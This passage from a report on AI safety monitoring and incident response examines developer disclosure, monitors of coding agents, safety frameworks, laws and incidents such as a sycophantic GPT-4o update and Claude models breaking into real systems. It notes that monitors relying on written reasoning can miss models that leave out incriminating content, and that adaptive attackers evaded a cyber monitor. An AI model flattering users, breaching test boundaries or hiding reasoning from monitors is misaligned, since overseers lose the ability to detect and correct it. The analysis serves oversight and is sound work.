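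METR saw extensive private data for its later assessment of research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, reasoning that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers cannot check how the conclusions follow from the missing evidence.

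Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft report with access to internal messages and code. The review called the misalignment section largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about its models, and that the company could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. They are useful, but a Claude model's review of Claude models does not replace an independent one. A trust that oversees the company can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so.

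Developers have other sensible reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows the exact score at which a classifier blocks an answer can adjust a request to stay just below it, and the clearest examples of failures may come from users' private conversations. But a developer can still publish what share of its traffic a monitor covers, how many planted failures it misses, how quickly someone responds to an alarm and who has the authority to stop a model. This information would help an attacker very little, and the coverage figure would have revealed the contractor gap.

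Giving reviewers access can solve part of the problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could follow a finding through to a response without disclosing the details, but the public would still have to trust their summary.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

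Readers can trace one finding in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra most of the way from evaluation to monitor. Astra never attacked the infrastructure of its hacking tests, but OpenAI warns that it might not respect boundaries elsewhere. The AI grader described earlier, which monitors OpenAI's internal coding agents, could detect such behaviour.

The signal is a weak point because the grader relies on written reasoning, where Astra is less likely to include incriminating information. Outsiders also can't tell from the flag counts how many flags would make OpenAI restrict the model.

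OpenAI goes further for behaviours whose rates it forecasts by replaying old conversations, because it can run the same grader on real traffic after release. Its test for whether a forecast change is statistically significant helps decide what to watch, but deciding when to respond also requires setting the rate that would be unacceptable.

Google DeepMind has described its two-stage monitor for cyberattack requests in more detail than it has described its responses. The monitor did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to it. To fully connect its evaluations and monitoring, Google would have to consider that result when estimating how much its models help attackers and when deciding what else to do.

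Its finding about shortcuts in training led to a rule instead of a monitor: Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accidental breach of that rule suggests it needs a monitor too, such as an automatic check before each training run that no penalty can apply to the reasoning. Anthropic added technical safeguards of this type in its spring overhaul.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers one month, and METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

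### Holding back a release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks.

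The previous section recommended this response when no available monitor reduces the risk enough. It is also expensive for the company, which makes it more credible than a promise to improve the filters while the company keeps putting new models on sale.

It is less clear what would end the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that it could last longer than six weeks "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That depends on Anthropic's own judgement, which outsiders cannot check. "Better filters" would also be too vague a criterion, because a filter can catch more attacks simply by refusing more ordinary requests, as Anthropic's first classifier did. A usable criterion would set a minimum number of hours that skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak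 and a maximum share of harmless requests refused.

### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score was backed with quotations and reasons. Among other things, the paper looked for a rule that resembles a trigger with its response. If a measure of risk reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company should pause.

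The table gives the median score for each part of the frameworks. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

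Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were lower on the practices most relevant to monitoring. Nine companies scored 10% or less on processes for identifying new kinds of risk, and ten scored between 0 and 10% on feeding newly found risks back into their risk models. Most frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. A monitor might therefore detect a new danger when the company has no written procedure for revising its risk assessment in response.

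Stelling and colleagues also found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition and said that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so an engineer can't derive a trigger from their wording.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic had the highest score in December 2025, when its classifiers had already been off on the contractor platforms for about seven months. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But the combined score of 54% shows that the companies could do much better just by copying one another.

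Research on the subject has a similar gap. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) examined five stages, from planning to mitigation. They left out "Monitoring and Review" to keep the scope manageable, but may add it later. They do report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Those organisations therefore have no complete list from which to derive monitors.

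Companies learn from the misuse they detect. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted in seven areas, including fraud and surveillance, and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The frameworks mostly don't promise this feedback. To judge whether it works, an outsider would need to know which safeguards changed after each case and whether the company also changed its estimate of the risk.

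### Must monitoring follow from the risk assessment?

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring developers to connect evaluation findings to monitoring for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to write a plan for monitoring the system, in proportion to its risks, after it goes on the market. They must collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime and check whether it still meets the law's requirements. Article 9 requires them to use these data to look for new risks.

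The link from monitoring back to the risk assessment is therefore explicit, but the rules for using the risk assessment to choose what to monitor are looser. Although a monitoring plan has to be proportionate to the risks, Article 72 does not require a monitor for each assumption or known failure. A provider could measure overall accuracy and never check the one condition its tests depended on.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

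Large general-purpose models fall under different rules. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of these models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must monitor their models after release to find out whether the risk is still acceptable and whether they need to update their report on the model. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

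Such a list of conditions is very similar to the counter-evidence in a safety case. A developer that took the list seriously would already know most of what to monitor, and could add a signal and a trigger to each condition. However, the code largely lets developers choose their monitoring methods. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never learn whether a company's monitors match its conditions.

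California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could discourage developers from committing to precise triggers, because a promise to suspend a model within 24 hours of a certain alarm is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider appropriate measures". Regulators could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks.

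At the federal level, the United States relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards will determine whether companies must base their monitoring on their risk assessments. They could require each company to show its auditors which monitor covers each assumption in its risk assessment and to prove that the monitor is running.

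## What do incidents show about monitors that were missing?

Incidents show which assumptions failed in practice, while safety frameworks and laws describe what developers intend or are required to monitor. For each incident, an engineer can ask which assumption failed, whether anyone already knew about the weakness, whether a monitor covered it, whether its trigger led to a response in time, and what the organisation added afterwards. The best sources are usually the organisations' own accounts, such as post-mortems and recall filings, although the organisations choose much of what goes into them.

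### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

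The results of automated behaviour tests were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one by giving it to a small share of users, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague impression, and it launched the update.

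The failed assumption was that answers people like are good for them. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as evidence that the model was ready, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people, much as TaxiNet's network can't be used to check its own position estimates.

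OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI mentions no threshold, so the response seems to have depended on staff recognising the problem. A more gradual rollout would have exposed fewer people, but the A/B test was already a small rollout, so going slower would not have revealed the problem any sooner unless someone was measuring sycophancy.

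OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the metrics look good. Under the second change, a tester's doubts could lead the company to block a release. The company could make this rule more precise by requiring that when two testers independently report the same concern, someone designs a test for it before release.

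### When users don't get the model that was tested

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the three faults the company eventually found: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

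The failed assumption was that the system serving users ran the model the same way as the test system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation. Anthropic explained in its September 17 technical post-mortem that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them to a routine change that day to how it spread traffic across servers.

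According to the post-mortem, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests initially went to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. The lower share is much harder to detect. Suppose the model normally solves 90% of a set of test tasks, but only 60% on a wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to such a server, the overall success rate falls by 0.24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, engineers would need to run about 97,000 tasks, compared with about 270 if 16% of requests went to a wrong server.

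If they tested each type of server separately, about 13 tasks per type would be enough, because the full drop from 90% to 60% would appear in one group.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Users' reports had helped it find the bugs, but they are an unreliable way to detect faults that users can't see, such as a classifier that has stopped running.

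### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee imposed restrictions again the next day.

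According to the filing, the cars in the May entries may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An engineer would need a different monitor for each cause. A simple rule can stop a car from entering a lane it recognises as closed. If the car doesn't recognise the closure, that rule never applies, so the monitor needs an independent signal, such as a list of planned closures. That list can't cover emergency work or a crew that moves its cones. Waymo updated the software and introduced better ways to identify planned construction zones.

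Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25. The failure recurred in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

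By October, this was a known failure, and Waymo was recording the incidents. The weak point was the trigger for restricting driving. In spring, a cluster of entries on one day led to restrictions almost immediately. In autumn, eight incidents over five weeks led to a software update, and freeway rides stopped only after the regulator acted. A rule set in June could, for example, have suspended freeway driving after any further entry until engineers had explained it. That would have stopped the rides weeks earlier. Such a rule would respond to one of the warning signs that Ratiu and colleagues proposed, violations that continue after a fix.

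Waymo's overall safety record is weak evidence of how safe its cars are around road workers, because road workers are present on very few of the millions of miles it averages over. Waymo could still object that such a strict trigger would interrupt a service with a good safety record. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, and it says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

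A monitor worked better in an earlier Waymo recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software classified some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Those cars then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing. The feature for not blocking such vehicles had existed before the release without causing this problem.

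Waymo's field monitoring found the first case on September 22, shortly after the company widely deployed the release. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. Because they were tracking violations of the safety property itself, they didn't need to foresee how the two features would interact.

The response was slower. The corrected software reached the whole fleet only on November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

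A monitor can also detect a hazard but trigger the wrong response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a higher-speed road could detect that a lane might be too flooded to cross, yet only slow down instead of stopping.

### Which failures had someone foreseen?

Two of Anthropic's incidents from the previous section belong in the same comparison: the break-ins during hacking tests and the failure to run misuse classifiers on contractor platforms. Unless stated otherwise, the table gives the time from the first known case to the main response.

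| Incident | Did anyone foresee the failure? | Was it monitored? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | Yes, staff had discussed the risk | Not before release | 3 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Apparently not | Only by tests that were too coarse | 30 days |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Apparently not this cause | Yes | 44 days until the first cars got the fix |
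| Waymo cars in closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Yes, after the spring incidents | Yes | About 6 weeks |
| Claude models breaking into real systems | Yes, system cards described the tendencies | In only some tests | About 3 months until anyone noticed the first case |
| Classifiers off for contractors | Apparently not | No | About 11 months |

The sycophantic update and the break-ins were foreseen but poorly monitored. In both cases, people in the company had relevant knowledge that didn't reach those who decided what to measure. OpenAI, for instance, had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. A simple remedy is to require a named monitor for every known failure listed in a system card, or a written reason for not having one.

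Hindsight makes choosing what to monitor look easier than it is. A large developer discusses far more risks than it can monitor, and most of them never cause an incident. A missing monitor is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake when staff had only discussed the problem than when it had already happened twice, as it had with Waymo's closed lanes by the autumn.

For the two Anthropic failures that apparently nobody foresaw, a monitor could have checked the general assumption that the deployed system matches the one described in the tests or safety case. An engineer can compare servers and settings without predicting what will go wrong. The school bus problem needed a different monitor, because the faulty software was an approved release running as intended.

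Six incidents are too few to estimate how common each type is, and the selection is biased because organisations can only publish incidents they have noticed and understood. Failures that nobody foresaw and nobody monitors are the least likely to appear in such a table.

### Incident reporting as a monitor

A developer normally sees only its own incidents, but a law that requires developers to report them works as a monitor for the whole industry. The reports are the signal, the definition of a reportable incident is the criterion, and the authority that receives the reports has to respond. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table summarises the California and New York laws, as enacted, and the EU's rules.

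| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
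| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
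| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread incidents |

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules means that the last row will have little practical effect before December 2027.

Under California's criterion, an authority would learn of very few of the incidents in this section. Neither the sycophantic update nor the disabled classifiers led to a documented death or catastrophe. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover this year's hacking incident at OpenAI either. This is probably because the law counts loss of control only if someone is hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the narrow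 scope a mistake.

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards. On November 18, California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

A broader definition would produce many more reports. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Reviewing 20,000 reports at an hour each would take one official more than ten years. As with other monitors, a second stage could sort the reports, sending serious incidents to an official immediately and the rest as monthly counts by type.

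The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's when the developer determines that one has occurred, so a failure that nobody monitors never triggers either deadline. If the missing classifiers had been reportable, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline and still informed the state almost a year after the problem began. Developers that look less carefully will also have less to report. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring developers to report when the incident first occurred as well as when they discovered it, and by treating a long gap between the two dates as a finding in its own right.

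### What aviation learns from near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had told the crew they were "cleared for approach", and they took this to mean they could descend immediately. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

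Two years later, the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the FAA, and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalize a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

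Near misses matter for monitoring because they reveal a failed assumption before it causes harm, and they are much more common than accidents. Waymo's eleven closed-lane entries in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so a rule that covered only crashes would have recorded none of them.

AI developers have some of the necessary parts. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising serious concerns and protects those who report certain dangers. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed the six incidents in September. But as with United's warning, other companies don't hear about problems reported through an internal channel.

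Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft for many airlines, so a report without names is hard to trace. But only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so rivals could often guess which one a detailed report came from. An independent body could publish only the type of failure, the assumption behind it and the check that would have found it. For the contractor platforms, the published entry could be as short as "a setting for internal use turned off both blocking and logging; comparing the number of exchanges answered with the number scored would have found this".

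Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Airlines therefore analyse data recorded on ordinary flights as well. AI developers could similarly count every action that a monitor blocked. These counts would show whether near misses are becoming more common, and staff reports would help explain why.

### Can a report be traced to a claim in the safety case?

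After an incident, the impact assessment described earlier starts from the claim or assumption that failed, but few incident reports identify it. The table lists the information an engineer would need and compares it with Waymo's filing on the spring freeway incidents, OpenAI's post-mortem, and the four items that SB 53 requires in a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

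| Information needed | Waymo filing | OpenAI post-mortem | SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the system and its settings | Partly | Partly | No |
| Conditions at the time, compared with those tested | Partly | No | No |
| Claim or assumption that failed | No | Partly | No |
| Test result that supported the claim | No | Partly | No |
| Whether the failure was already known, and since when | Partly | Partly | No |
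| Monitors that were running, their readings and their triggers | No | Partly | No |
| Dates of the first case, detection and response | Partly | Yes | Date of the incident only |
| Miles driven or conversations held, to calculate a rate | No | No | No |
| The fix, and what would show that it had failed | Fix only | Fix only | No |

OpenAI's post-mortem contains the most information because it covers the pre-release tests and why they missed the problem, but it omits the test scores and the number of conversations that went wrong. Waymo's filing has a good chronology, but its cause field is blank, so the reader has to find the explanation in the defect description. An official could use SB 53's four items to count incidents but not to work out which assumptions keep failing, although a developer can add more to the description.

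The EU's code of practice comes closest to the list. It calls for the chain of events, the model involved, a root-cause analysis that covers safeguard failures, and any related patterns from post-release monitoring, including near misses. It doesn't explicitly call for developers to identify which claim in their earlier risk assessment was wrong.

Without a shared identifier, it can be hard to tell whether two accounts describe the same event. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter writes that three Waymo cars entered a closure near Burlingame on November 5, while the recall filing, as Rivers reports it, has three entries on November 9. Waymo updated its software on November 6, so the Burlingame entry is evidence against that update only if it happened after the update.

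Most of the missing information would take little work to record if the safety case already numbered its claims, as Anthropic's risk report does. In Waymo's case, the report on the first closed-lane entry in October could have cited a claim such as "since the June update, the cars recognise closed freeway lanes", along with the tests supporting it and the miles driven since. Anyone who read the report would have known that the claim needed rechecking, more than a month before California banned the cars from its freeways.
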